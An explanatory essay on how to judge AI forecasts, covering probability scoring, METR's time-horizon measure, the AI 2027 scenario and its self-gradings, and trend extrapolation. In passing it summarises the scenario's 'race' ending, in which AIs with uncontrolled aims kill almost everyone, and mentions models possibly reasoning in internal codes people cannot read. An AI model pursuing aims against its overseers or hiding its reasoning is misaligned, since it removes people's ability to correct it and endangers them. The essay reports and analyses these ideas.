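# How to judge AI forecasts on thin evidence, using testable claims, bets, scoring and track records

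## What AI forecasts claim and why the evidence is thin

AI forecasters try to predict what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, when, and how this will affect jobs, science and human safety. They include researchers, company heads, investors and hobbyists, and they disagree widely. Some expect AI to outdo people at most intellectual work within a few years, while others expect a useful technology that spreads over decades, as electricity did. Nobody can check a claim about 2035 today, so people who want to compare forecasters have borrowed methods from intelligence analysis, weather forecasting and gambling. They write predictions that can be checked later, make bets, score probabilities and keep records.

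A forecast can't be judged if it is too vague to be wrong. Two people can agree that "AI will transform the economy within a few years" and expect very different things. One may expect economic growth to triple and most office jobs to vanish by 2029. The other may expect a change like the arrival of e-mail, with new tools on every desk and a small rise in productivity. If nearly every office uses AI in 2030 and the economy grows at its usual pace, the second person will feel vindicated, but the first can reply that "a few years" have not yet passed, and they still won't know whose forecast was better.

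American intelligence analysts had the same problem in 1951, when they told the State Department that a Soviet invasion of Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent of the CIA meant a chance of about 65%, but an official who read the report had assumed it was much lower. Kent then asked his colleagues what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has run forecasting tournaments for decades, and the journalist Dan Gardner retell the story in their Wall Street Journal article *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts* (2015).

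### Kinds of forecast

A *probability forecast* states the chance of an event as a number between 0 and 1, or gives a range for a quantity and the chance that the range contains the true value. "There is a 20% chance that the US economy grows by more than 5% in 2029" is a forecast of an event, and "There is an 80% chance that growth in 2029 lies between 1% and 4%" is a forecast of a quantity. To *resolve* a forecast is to judge it true, false or void under written rules called *resolution criteria*. For these examples, the criteria might specify which agency's growth figure counts and the day on which to read it, because agencies revise their figures.

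A *scenario forecast* is a story about the future that gives dates for events and makes many linked claims. The best-known one about AI is *AI 2027* by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), who found most claims about the future "frustratingly vague" and wrote theirs as a detailed chronology.

An *extrapolation* extends a curve fitted to past data. In AI the data usually come from *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks on which researchers score one model after another. A benchmark score such as 62% means little outside its own test, so METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, devised a measure in units that anyone can picture. Its *time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a given success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, built it in three steps. They paid professionals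 to do many of the 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed them, with researchers' estimates filling some gaps. They had each AI model attempt the same tasks about eight times. Then they fitted a curve for the model's chance of success, *p*, on a task that takes a person time *t*. With natural logarithms, their equation comes to

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where *h* and *β* are numbers estimated for each model. When *t* equals *h* the formula gives one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The number *β* governs how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. For the 80% time horizon, (t/h)^β has to equal one quarter, which always means a shorter task. In practice Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% ones. OpenAI's o3 model, for example, had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes.

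The time horizon describes how hard a task is, though people often misread it as the time an AI can work by itself. The model usually finishes much faster than a person would. Its success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are also self-contained and have clear tests of success, unlike a good deal of paid work.

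Kwa and colleagues extended their curve and forecast that the 50% horizon would reach one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. The forecast holds only if the trend continues and carries over from their tasks to real work.

### What a probability claims

A probability is commonly understood either as a frequency, such as the share of coin tosses that land heads over a thousand tosses (about half), or as a degree of belief, meaning how strongly a person expects something given what they know. *Not Even Wrong*, an essay from the Cosmos Institute, gives the example of someone who puts 50% on a meeting being a waste of time. That number doesn't come from a record of past meetings. Forecasts of one-off events are degrees of belief, whether they concern AI, elections or ceasefires.

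One outcome rarely refutes a forecast. If a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance and it happens, she has seen something she expected one time in five. Tetlock and Gardner give the example of a prediction market that put a 75% chance on the US Supreme Court striking down President Obama's health-care law. The court upheld the law, and a prominent *New York Times* journalist called the forecast wrong, although it had left a 25% chance of that result.

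Even a single outcome is some evidence about a forecaster. If she gave an event 20% and a rival gave it 60%, the event's happening favours the rival by three to one. Several outcomes can be stronger evidence. If three unconnected events that she gave 20% each all happen, either her numbers were too low or she was unlucky, because her own numbers put the chance of that at less than one in a hundred. Tetlock used long runs of such questions to identify *superforecasters*, people chosen for high accuracy in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions that resolved within months or a year or so. Harvard Kennedy School (2026), reporting on a panel where he spoke, says they think in probabilities, revise them as evidence comes in, and commit to specific numbers.

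### Why the evidence is thin

Forecasters usually start from similar past cases, which they call a *reference class*. An insurer, for example, prices a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. For AI there are few past cases, and people disagree about which ones are similar. People have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who doubt the value of many AI risk estimates, argue that none of these bears on whether anyone will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it. By contrast, astronomers can estimate the risk of a civilisation-ending asteroid impact, though none has been recorded, by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts, because the system is purely physical. Narayanan and Kapoor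 grant that uniqueness is a matter of degree. Tetlock has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro seemed unprecedented in 2015 but belonged to the wider class of failed negotiations. *AI 2027* concedes that its own subject departs further from past cases than a third world war would.

Where numbers exist, the series are short. The METR trend in the 2025 paper rests on 12 leading models released over six years. The newest, o3, lay above the long-run line, which might mean that progress had sped up in 2024 or might be a passing bump, and 12 points are little evidence either way. Small differences in how one reads such a series can lead to very different long-range forecasts. In a note on the paper's limitations that METR (2026) published in January, one of the paper's main authors cites the forecasting model built by the group behind *AI 2027*. One setting in that model controls how much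 the growth in time horizons will itself accelerate. Few data exist to fix that setting, and changing it can move the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. A benchmark *saturates* when models solve nearly everything in it, after which it can no longer distinguish a good model from a better one. Its measurements become imprecise well before that point. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes because the test suite had too few long tasks. By May 2026, METR was warning readers that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

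The remedy is to change the tasks, but this can make earlier forecasts ambiguous. In January 2026 METR enlarged its test suite from 170 tasks to 228, adding 73, dropping 15 and revising 53. In November it added much longer and more open-ended tasks, in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title includes the phrase "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that one new task required models to design evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of the designs useful. Kapoor welcomed the change, and the new suite is probably a better test. But anyone who predicted in 2025 what "the METR time horizon" would be at the end of 2026 now has to say which suite of tasks they meant.

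It is also unclear how well any such suite reflects real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor and writer Ramez Naam uses data released by OpenAI and Google to argue that models manage much shorter tasks in those companies' everyday work than the benchmark curves suggest.

Many of the outcomes people care about come too late for forecasters to learn from them. A weather forecaster finds out the next morning whether it rained and can adjust. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts and superforecasters gave probabilities that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Most of them will not live to see that date, and if extinction did happen, nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

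The evidence is thin partly because outside forecasters can't see some of it. Anthropic let METR's staff see internal evidence for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which METR published in November 2026. Anthropic then redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. More openness would help outside forecasters, but perhaps less than they might hope, because METR's staff and Anthropic's own researchers remained very unsure how to interpret much of the withheld material.

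### Do the numbers mean anything?

Some critics conclude from this that a probability given on such evidence is empty. Their usual target is "P(doom)", slang for a person's probability that AI will cause a catastrophe such as human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case. They see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to argue from past cases, but here there are no suitable ones. The second is to deduce it from a trusted theory, as with the asteroids, but nobody has such a theory of technology and politics. The third is to appeal to the forecaster's own judgement, and they call the resulting figures "feelings dressed up as numbers".

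Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record does not justify the last option. If a forecaster with an excellent record on elections announced that aliens would land within a year, few people would believe her, because skill at predicting elections tells us little about skill at predicting alien landings. Track records are also a poor way to identify people who exaggerate very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true chance of everything, but one of them never gives a number below 1%. They estimate that if the two answered different sets of questions, it would take many millions of scored forecasts to show which was better. They object to governments imposing real burdens on people based on figures that no one can explain to them, but not to the forecasting as research.

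Tim Harford, writing in the *Financial Times* in September 2026, is milder. Prompted by an Anthropic researcher who had just put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, he asks whether trading such figures is a way to start a serious conversation or to avoid one. He also describes a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power. They never thought hard about whether that power would sit in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles, so even a perfectly accurate forecast might have been no use to them.

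In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) describes pundits who seem to make bold predictions without committing to any. They describe a vivid prospect but leave out the conditions, the date and the likelihood. He thinks this is quite rational, because an eminent person who states a number can at best keep his standing and may well lose some of it. But vague forecasts can mislead the people who have to act on them. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, as Friedman, Baker and colleagues recount, military planners privately put the chance of success at about 30%. They wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance", and he took that to mean the odds were good.

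Tetlock seems plainly right on that point. Thirty per cent may have been a poor estimate, but Kennedy would have known what his planners believed and could have asked them why. The critics are also right that stating a number doesn't make it reliable. The two sides are closer than they sound. The Cosmos Institute essay scorns P(doom) but praises researchers who made early, testable bets on how AI would improve with scale. Harford notes that Tetlock is now involved in forecasting smaller AI disasters, such as the loss of a thousand lives, after which people could still check the forecasts.

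The essay's main objection is that no outcome could show a P(doom) of 30% to be wrong. This is true, but it applies almost as much to a single 17% forecast of a ceasefire, which the essay accepts. The ceasefire forecast is credible because the same person has given a 17% chance to hundreds of other events, and about 17% of them happened. So the disagreement is over how well a forecaster's record on quick, familiar questions predicts their accuracy on slow, unfamiliar ones.

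Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suspects that people disagree about P(doom) partly because they use one number to express both how likely catastrophe is and how much they know. He imagines that you have seen three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Going by those faces, the chance of rolling a star might be 1/3. But your evidence guarantees only one star in six, which he calls the *belief*, and allows as many as four in six, the *plausibility*. The gap between the two is ignorance, which "1/3" alone doesn't show. Similarly, an expert who gives extinction a 25% chance may put 0.25 of her certainty on catastrophe and 0.75 against, with nothing left over. Or she may put 0.001 on catastrophe, 0.003 against and 0.996 on "I don't know", which also gives 25% once she sets the ignorance aside. Lohn wants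 policymakers to ask separately how strong the evidence is on each side. That seems sensible to ask of anyone with a P(doom), though it makes the answers harder to grade, since the usual scoring formulas take a single probability.

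## Scenario forecasts: what they assert and how they are graded

A scenario is harder to score than a P(doom) because it makes many claims and puts a probability on few of them. *AI 2027* is the best case to study. It came out in April 2025 with dates and figures, and the team that wrote it graded it against events twice in 2026.

### What AI 2027 asserts

Five people wrote AI 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had published an earlier scenario in 2021 and founded the AI Futures Project to produce a sequel. Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting programme at RAND, an American think tank. Thomas Larsen had founded an AI policy group, and Romeo Dean was finishing a computer science degree at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their material as a story. Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more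 than 100 people.

Alexander outlined the plot in *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. In the scenario, AI *agents*, programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 the agents that write software become good enough to speed up AI research, which produces better agents, which speed up the research further. Forecasters call this loop an *intelligence explosion* or a *takeoff*. AI passes human level around mid-2027 and by early 2028 reaches *superintelligence*, meaning that it far outdoes the best people at almost all mental work. Meanwhile the US government forms close ties with the AI companies, much like those it has with defence contractors, and China steals the leading American model and nearly keeps pace.

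The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the fictional leading company, OpenBrain, presses on with AIs whose aims it does not control, and they eventually kill almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the company falls back on a safer design and people stay in charge, though only a few hold much power. The authors wrote the race ending first, then added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. At most one ending can come true, so anyone grading the scenario has to begin with the part before the split.

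### The most likely year and the median year

The title led some readers to think that the authors simply expected superhuman AI in 2027. In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that 2027 had been their *mode*, the single most likely year, and that their *medians* were somewhat later. A median is the date a forecaster thinks is as likely to prove too early as too late.

The mode and the median come apart when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. Suppose a forecaster spreads her belief like this:

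| Year of arrival | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 25% | 25% |
| 2028 | 20% | 45% |
| 2029 | 15% | 60% |
| 2030 | 10% | 70% |
| 2031 to 2040 | 20% | 90% |
| Later or never | 10% | 100% |

Her mode is 2027, because she gives it 25% and every other year less. Her median is 2029, the year in which her cumulative probability passes 50%. She can truthfully say that 2027 is the most likely year and still think there is a 75% chance that the event won't happen that year.

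The forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) have a longer tail on the late side. They estimate when an *automated coder* will arrive, meaning an AI so good that the leading company would sooner lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland's median was January 2030, with a 10% chance of arrival before June 2027 and a 10% chance of arrival after October 2070. The early date is about two and a half years before his median, and the late date is about forty years after it.

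When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's own median for the intelligence explosion had already slipped to 2028. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which leaves about one chance in five that events move that fast or faster. If 2027 ends without superhuman AI, this will count only mildly against the authors. The forecaster in the table gave that outcome a 75% chance, while a sceptic who put 2% on superhuman AI arriving by then gave it 98%, so the evidence would favour the sceptic by about 1.3 to one.

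The way *AI 2027* was written may have made its dates earlier. The first draft was written one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, then scrapped, and the process was repeated. A writer who picks the most likely next event at every stage tends to date the ending too early. Suppose three steps have to happen in turn, and each has a 40% chance of taking one year, a 35% chance of taking two and a 25% chance of taking three. A writer who picks the most likely length for each step gets a story that takes three years. But the chance that all three steps take one year each is only 6.4%, and the most likely total is five years, at about 27%. *AI 2027* also had numerical models to check its dates against, so it is hard to say how much the writing method affected them.

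### Why a detailed story rarely comes true as written

A story comes true in full only if every part of it does. If it has ten steps, and each is 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all ten is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. An eleventh such step would lower it to below 9%. Yet people often find a story more believable as it gains detail. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this error in 1983 and named it the *conjunction fallacy*. They asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then break off relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, although an invasion followed by a break in relations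 can't be more likely than a break in relations alone.

Lunt (2025), in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, makes a related complaint about the 193 pages of research behind the scenario. A programmer who thinks the timeline in *AI 2027* is far too fast, he suspects that in an argument that long, each step adds uncertainty "until the whole thing is worthless". He examined one step, the time from an AI that codes better than any human to one that does AI research better than any human. *AI 2027* lists four possibilities for this step and estimates how long each would take without help from AI. It gives 15% to no extra time, 25% to two years, and 30% to each of two obstacles that would take five years. Lunt traced these numbers to the forecasters' own judgement. He thinks the percentages are close to an even split because nobody knew enough to say anything else.

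Kokotajlo and colleagues never claimed that their story would come true in full. They write that being concrete meant "depicting one of many possible futures", and that it would let people work out years later who had been right. On this view, a scenario is a reference path. Events will seldom match it exactly, but readers can compare the two along the way and see whether events are running behind schedule.

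The conjunction argument also has a logical limit, because the 11% is the chance of the story, and its ending can come about in other ways. If other routes to superintelligence add 30 percentage points, the ending has a 41% chance. So multiplying together the steps of one scenario can't refute a forecast of early superintelligence. Likewise, a reader who finds the story plausible hasn't learned much about how likely the ending is.

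If closeness is what counts, a grader has to separate the claims that the conclusion depends on from the decoration. The takeoff in *AI 2027* depends on at least five things:

- Coding agents keep improving quickly.
- Those agents make AI research much faster.
- The gains continue after AI has overtaken the best human researchers.
- Companies have enough computing power to run the experiments.
- Nobody stops the process.

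Five claims at 80% each have a joint chance of 33%, so the conjunction argument still weakens the forecast, but much less than it would if every sentence in the story had to be true. The rest of the story doesn't depend on the advertisement in which an agent orders a burrito, or on whether programmers give their agents instructions through the chat program Slack. China's theft of the model is in between, because it drives the arms race and so matters to the endings, but AI research could speed up without it.

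### How the authors graded 2025

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) covers events up to the end of 2025. The group gave each numerical prediction a *pace of progress* multiplier, where 1 means that progress was as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means it was half as fast.

When *AI 2027* came out, investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion. The scenario had the valuation reaching $500 billion in June 2025, two to three months after publication. OpenAI reached that figure in October, after about six months. Dividing the predicted time by the actual time gives between 0.33 and 0.5 times the scenario's pace. Lifland later gave the official grade as 44%.

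The group estimated that, across all the numerical predictions, progress ran at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario's worst miss on a benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software problems. The best score was 72% at the start, and the scenario predicted 85% by mid-2025. The best model reached 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13. Respondents to a separate forecasting survey also overestimated progress on this benchmark, expecting 88% by the end of the year when the actual figure was 81%.

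Revenue, by contrast, was higher than forecast. In the scenario, the leading company reached $18 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2025, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. The survey's respondents had guessed about half of what the leading companies earned together. Spending on computing power was mostly on schedule. The possible exception was the largest training run. The group's best guess was that no company had done one substantially larger than that of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, but the group was unsure because companies keep these figures secret.

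The prediction that matters most to the takeoff is also the hardest to check. It concerns *uplift*, which is how many times faster AI research goes because of AI's help. In the scenario, uplift in the software side of that research reaches 1.9 by the end of 2026. No instrument measures this. In METR's randomised trial of early-2025 coding tools, open-source developers took longer on tasks when they could use AI. In a later survey, Anthropic's technical staff gave a median estimate that AI doubled their coding speed. After METR's trial, the forecasters lowered their uplift estimate for early 2025, and their new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the start of that year.

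The group judged most of its qualitative claims to be on pace, but some were much easier to get right than others. As the scenario predicted, agents that shop and book travel appeared in 2025 and struggled to find users. The passage on how companies train a model to follow a written specification was already true in April 2025, and the group calls it an easy prediction. The group clearly missed on OpenBrain's lead over its rivals, which it had put at three to nine months. It now thinks the top American companies were zero to two months apart. This error matters because a company two months ahead has little room to slow down before a rival overtakes it.

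Some claims were too loosely worded to grade. The scenario predicted that 2025 would have no incidents as extreme as the chatbot outbursts of 2023 and 2024. In the "MechaHitler" affair, xAI's chatbot Grok produced praise of Hitler. A footnote had excluded outbursts that users provoked, but this one was partly provoked and partly spontaneous, so the AI Futures Project left the prediction unresolved. The scenario also predicted that companies would update their models "frequently". One reader told the group that he had taken this to mean every day or every week, and gave the prediction a B or B-minus. The group replied that the scenario places that kind of learning in early 2027.

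### How choices by the grader move the result

The 65% depends on the method of averaging. When the AI Futures Project averaged by category of prediction, the results it displayed ranged from 58% to 66%. Averaging the individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These are higher because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which was mostly on schedule, and those seven get nearly half the weight in a plain average. The group prefers categories because its main uncertainty is how capable an AI a given amount of computing power will produce, which computing forecasts cannot resolve. This reason is fair, and using categories lowered the group's own grade, but the choice would be more convincing if the group had made it before seeing the results.

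An error in a graph had a larger effect on a single item. The authors had circulated a chart of METR's 80% time horizon, with a curve for how it would grow if *AI 2027* were right. They later found that they had drawn the curve wrongly. Against the misdrawn curve reality was moving at 0.66 of the predicted pace, and against a central curve from the model itself it was moving at 1.04. A grader who trusted the picture would have called progress a third too slow, while one who reran the model would have called it on time. (Other critics have attacked the model's curve itself, which is a separate matter.)

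*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside assessment from that autumn, graded the predictions for mid-2025 and found that those dated August had essentially come true by the end of September. A one-month delay means that about five months of predicted progress took six, or roughly 0.83 times the predicted pace. The grader admitted that these were the easiest predictions to verify.

Such differences matter because the group used the grade to calculate a new date for the takeoff. The scenario puts the takeoff between the start and end of 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, those 21 to 33 months become 32 to 51, which puts the takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. The group then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, and got mid-2028 to mid-2030. Using the median of 84% instead of 65% in the first calculation moves the start of the takeoff seven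 months earlier, to about May 2027.

The same arithmetic could postpone a failing scenario instead of rejecting it. A grade of 30% would have moved the takeoff to 2031 and left the story unchanged. The group's method includes asking whether events are "veering off in a different direction entirely", but it gives no threshold for deciding that they are.

The AI Futures Project graded the scenario again in August 2026 and estimated that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Kokotajlo used 75% as his working figure, which would bring an automated coder in mid-2027. At 60%, it would come in early 2028. The rise from 65% to 75% is not a measured acceleration, because the group also changed the list of predictions it graded. It dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench miss, and the computing predictions for late 2025. It also began to estimate uplift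 separately for public models and those companies keep internal.

The largest numerical error in August was about how much the public thinks about AI. The survey the authors had chosen showed no increase, but they thought AI was plainly more prominent than a year before and wondered whether they had picked the wrong measure. They also conceded an error on China. In the scenario, the Chinese government has merged the country's AI projects and made computing power a national priority by mid-2026. The authors had not heard of this happening and, though they are not China experts, thought they would have if it had.

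### The dispute over research speed-up

The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% averaged the wrong things. It argued that benchmark scores and data centres are only loosely connected to what AI can do in the world, while the feedback loop depends on uplift. The forecasters themselves graded uplift at 17%.

Kokotajlo and Lifland both answered in the comments. Kokotajlo said that uplift had grown about as fast as predicted, but from a lower starting point than the authors had believed. The starting point can change the grade a lot. Suppose, as an invented example, that the scenario had uplift rising from 1.20 to 1.50 over the year, but it turns out to have started at 1.00 and reached 1.25. Measured from the original starting point, uplift gained 0.05 of the predicted 0.30, or 17% of the predicted pace. Measured from the corrected one, it gained 0.25, or 83%. Lifland's reply at one point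 describes the real grade as "17% slower" than predicted, which is probably a slip, since he also calls the number low. The blogger accepted the clarification and added two corrections.

The reply explains the 17% figure but does not remove the problem. If the authors overestimated how useful AI was at the start, reality is still behind the scenario, because the scenario's takeoff begins when uplift reaches a certain level. The authors accept this. But the 17% figure cannot show that AI's contribution to research was growing at a sixth of the expected speed.

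They also disagreed about revenue and valuation, which together received an official grade of 80%. Valuation scored 44%, so revenue must have scored about 116%. Lifland said that by the time of the exchange, revenue had moved further ahead and valuations were about on trend. A commenter noted that OpenAI's last official valuation was $852 billion, short of the scenario's $1 trillion for April 2026. The reply was that OpenAI and Anthropic had both passed $1 trillion on secondary markets, where people trade stakes in private companies. Whether the prediction came true depends on whether it is judged by official valuations or secondary-market prices.

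Second Thoughts agreed that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue of around $60 billion a year was astonishing for such a young technology. But it considered that revenue low for systems as capable as the benchmarks suggest, and took the gap as a sign that firms find it hard to fit AI into their work. Kokotajlo and Lifland see the same revenue as evidence that many firms are managing to do so.

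One reader in that discussion raised what seems to be the most serious doubt about grading *AI 2027* at all. He said that it is really two stories, one in which AI improves in the ordinary way until early 2027 and another in which it leaps within months to doing most office work. Every grade so far covers only the first story, and good grades there do little to support the second. The authors stretch the whole timeline by one multiplier, which assumes that the pace of the first story predicts the pace of the second.

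### The autumn 2026 update

METR's assessment of Anthropic provided new evidence on the feedback loop in November 2026. METR compared how fast the company's models were improving on a composite of benchmark scores before and after October 2025. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR estimated that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

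Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's help was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, which put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The 1.7 comes from taking four fifths of an extra 0.9, which is about 0.7, and adding it to 1. The ends of METR's interval would give 1.4 and 2.4.

The figure of 1.7 and the scenario's figure of 1.9 for the end of 2026 measure different things. The 1.9 is the speed-up in software research alone, while the 1.7 is the speed-up in all progress, including progress from added computing power. If software research and added computing power each contributed half of progress, and AI sped up only software research, that research would have to run 2.4 times as fast to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast.

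All the forecasters in the update now expect that an AI able to replace a company's whole research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows the work. They put the chance that AI able to do all office work will arrive before 2028 at 35% to 65%. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, then the most bullish of them, had put his median for the AI that could replace research staff at the end of 2028.

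Their forecasting also failed here, in the opposite direction from the failure they reported in February. Less than three months earlier, even the fastest version of their model had given a speed-up of 1.7 by November less than a 4% chance. They looked for the fault in the model but reached no firm conclusion. The surprise is a reason to doubt the model and, given Anthropic's redactions, some reason to doubt the observation too. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who found that METR's assessment "is missing too much". METR's Ajeya Cotra, though much more alarmed, agreed that the debate urgently needed more and better evidence.

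The group's dates had already moved in both directions within the year. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), published in December, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. Forecasters ought to change their minds when evidence arrives, but anyone planning around one of these dates should know that it took little evidence to shift it.

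Others read the autumn's news differently. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the update is in the right direction but somewhat too large, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. Naam compares the path in *AI 2027* with tasks from real work inside OpenAI, and finds that the length of task AI could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the scenario required. Both he and METR could be right, because their data come from different companies and METR's rate is based on benchmark scores. In that case, AI would be improving very fast on tasks with clear answers and much more slowly on the rest, and the takeoff would depend on which kind of task limits research.

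### A rival set of predictions

Alexander had said he hoped people would find the scenario wrong and write their own. Lunt wrote one in 2025, with about twenty predictions for the end of 2027. He mainly argues that large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, will stop improving much because they are good at recall and step-by-step work but bad at making new connections. His list is shorter and clearer than *AI 2027* but less useful to a grader.

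| Lunt's prediction for the end of 2027 | Could someone grade it? |
|---|---|
| The market for AI companions at least doubles | Yes, given an agreed source for its size |
| Language models still reason in text, and not in internal codes that people can't read | Yes, if companies disclose it |
| AI does not make it possible to produce a game of 2025 quality in one month by July 2027 | Mostly, given a test of quality |
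| AI is not "meaningfully" improving itself | Not without a threshold |
| AI can't tell new, funny jokes "except by accident" | No, since any success could be an accident |
| "Nothing particularly scary happens" | No |

The prediction about reasoning in text is the most useful of these because *AI 2027* predicts the opposite, with the leading company abandoning text in March 2027. Most of the other items depend on vague words such as "substantially" or "a large number", and Lunt gives no probabilities. His task is also easier than that of *AI 2027* in one respect, because many of his predictions are that a dramatic event will not happen, and most dramatic events don't happen in any given two years.

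The conjunction argument applies to Lunt as well. Twenty independent predictions at 90% each have only a 12% chance of all coming true, so a few misses would not discredit his view, just as the SWE-bench score does not discredit *AI 2027*. Whether language models stall matters more, but METR's finding already shows how loosely he worded that prediction. If AI made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast in 2026, Kokotajlo could say that it was meaningfully improving itself, and Lunt could answer that people still chose the research and directed the work. Lunt's prediction is too vague to settle which of them was right.

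## Trend extrapolation: how far a fitted curve can be trusted

The AI Futures Project and Naam drew opposite lessons from the autumn of 2026, both by extending curves. Anyone who extends a curve makes three claims, any of which can be false while the other two are true: that the curve fits the past data, that whatever produced those data will continue at the same pace, and that the quantity on the chart represents something people care about. For example, someone who uses METR's data to forecast that AI will soon do a month of a programmer's work assumes that METR's points lie along a line, that the line will continue, and that METR's tasks resemble a programmer's job.

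### How the choice of data moves the date

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours. A working month is 167 hours, or 13.9 times as long, so the horizon has to double 3.8 times to reach one month. In January 2026, METR published three doubling times, which differ only in how far back the data go.

| Data included | Doubling time | Time for 3.8 doublings | Month reached |
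|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 338 days | January 2027 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 498 days | June 2027 |
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 747 days | February 2028 |

The arithmetic in all three rows is sound and uses the same organisation's data, but the dates they give span 13 months. Even the latest date is earlier than the whole range that Kwa and colleagues forecast in 2025, because newer models were well above the old trend line.

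METR calculated these rates before March 2026, when it corrected its method and lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The correction would change the rates only slightly, because a 20% cut is about a third of a doubling. At the end of a two-year series, it would lengthen a doubling time of 89 days to about 93.

Fitting a curve to a long period of data smooths out flukes but includes years when companies built AI differently. Using only recent data avoids that problem but leaves few models to fit. METR's original report mentioned a possible speed-up, but *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January figures, notes that this was based on only six data points. The post puts the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months, or tenfold growth in a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the original seven months.

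The apparent trend also depends on which success rate is plotted. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model had a record 50% horizon but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, about the same as older models. In late 2025, then, progress looked rapid at the 50% success rate but stalled at 80%. The stall was brief, since Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* gives an 80% horizon of four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026.

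Forecasters also have to decide which models to count. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had sped up 1.9 times included unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz says he thinks those models rule out a single jump at Mythos with otherwise no change of pace, though he grants that one could argue for it on the public models alone. Before METR added the unreleased models, Anthropic's own estimate had been 1.7. The baseline is also uncertain, because METR warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If growth then was a fifth below normal, a rate 1.9 times as fast is only about 1.5 times normal.

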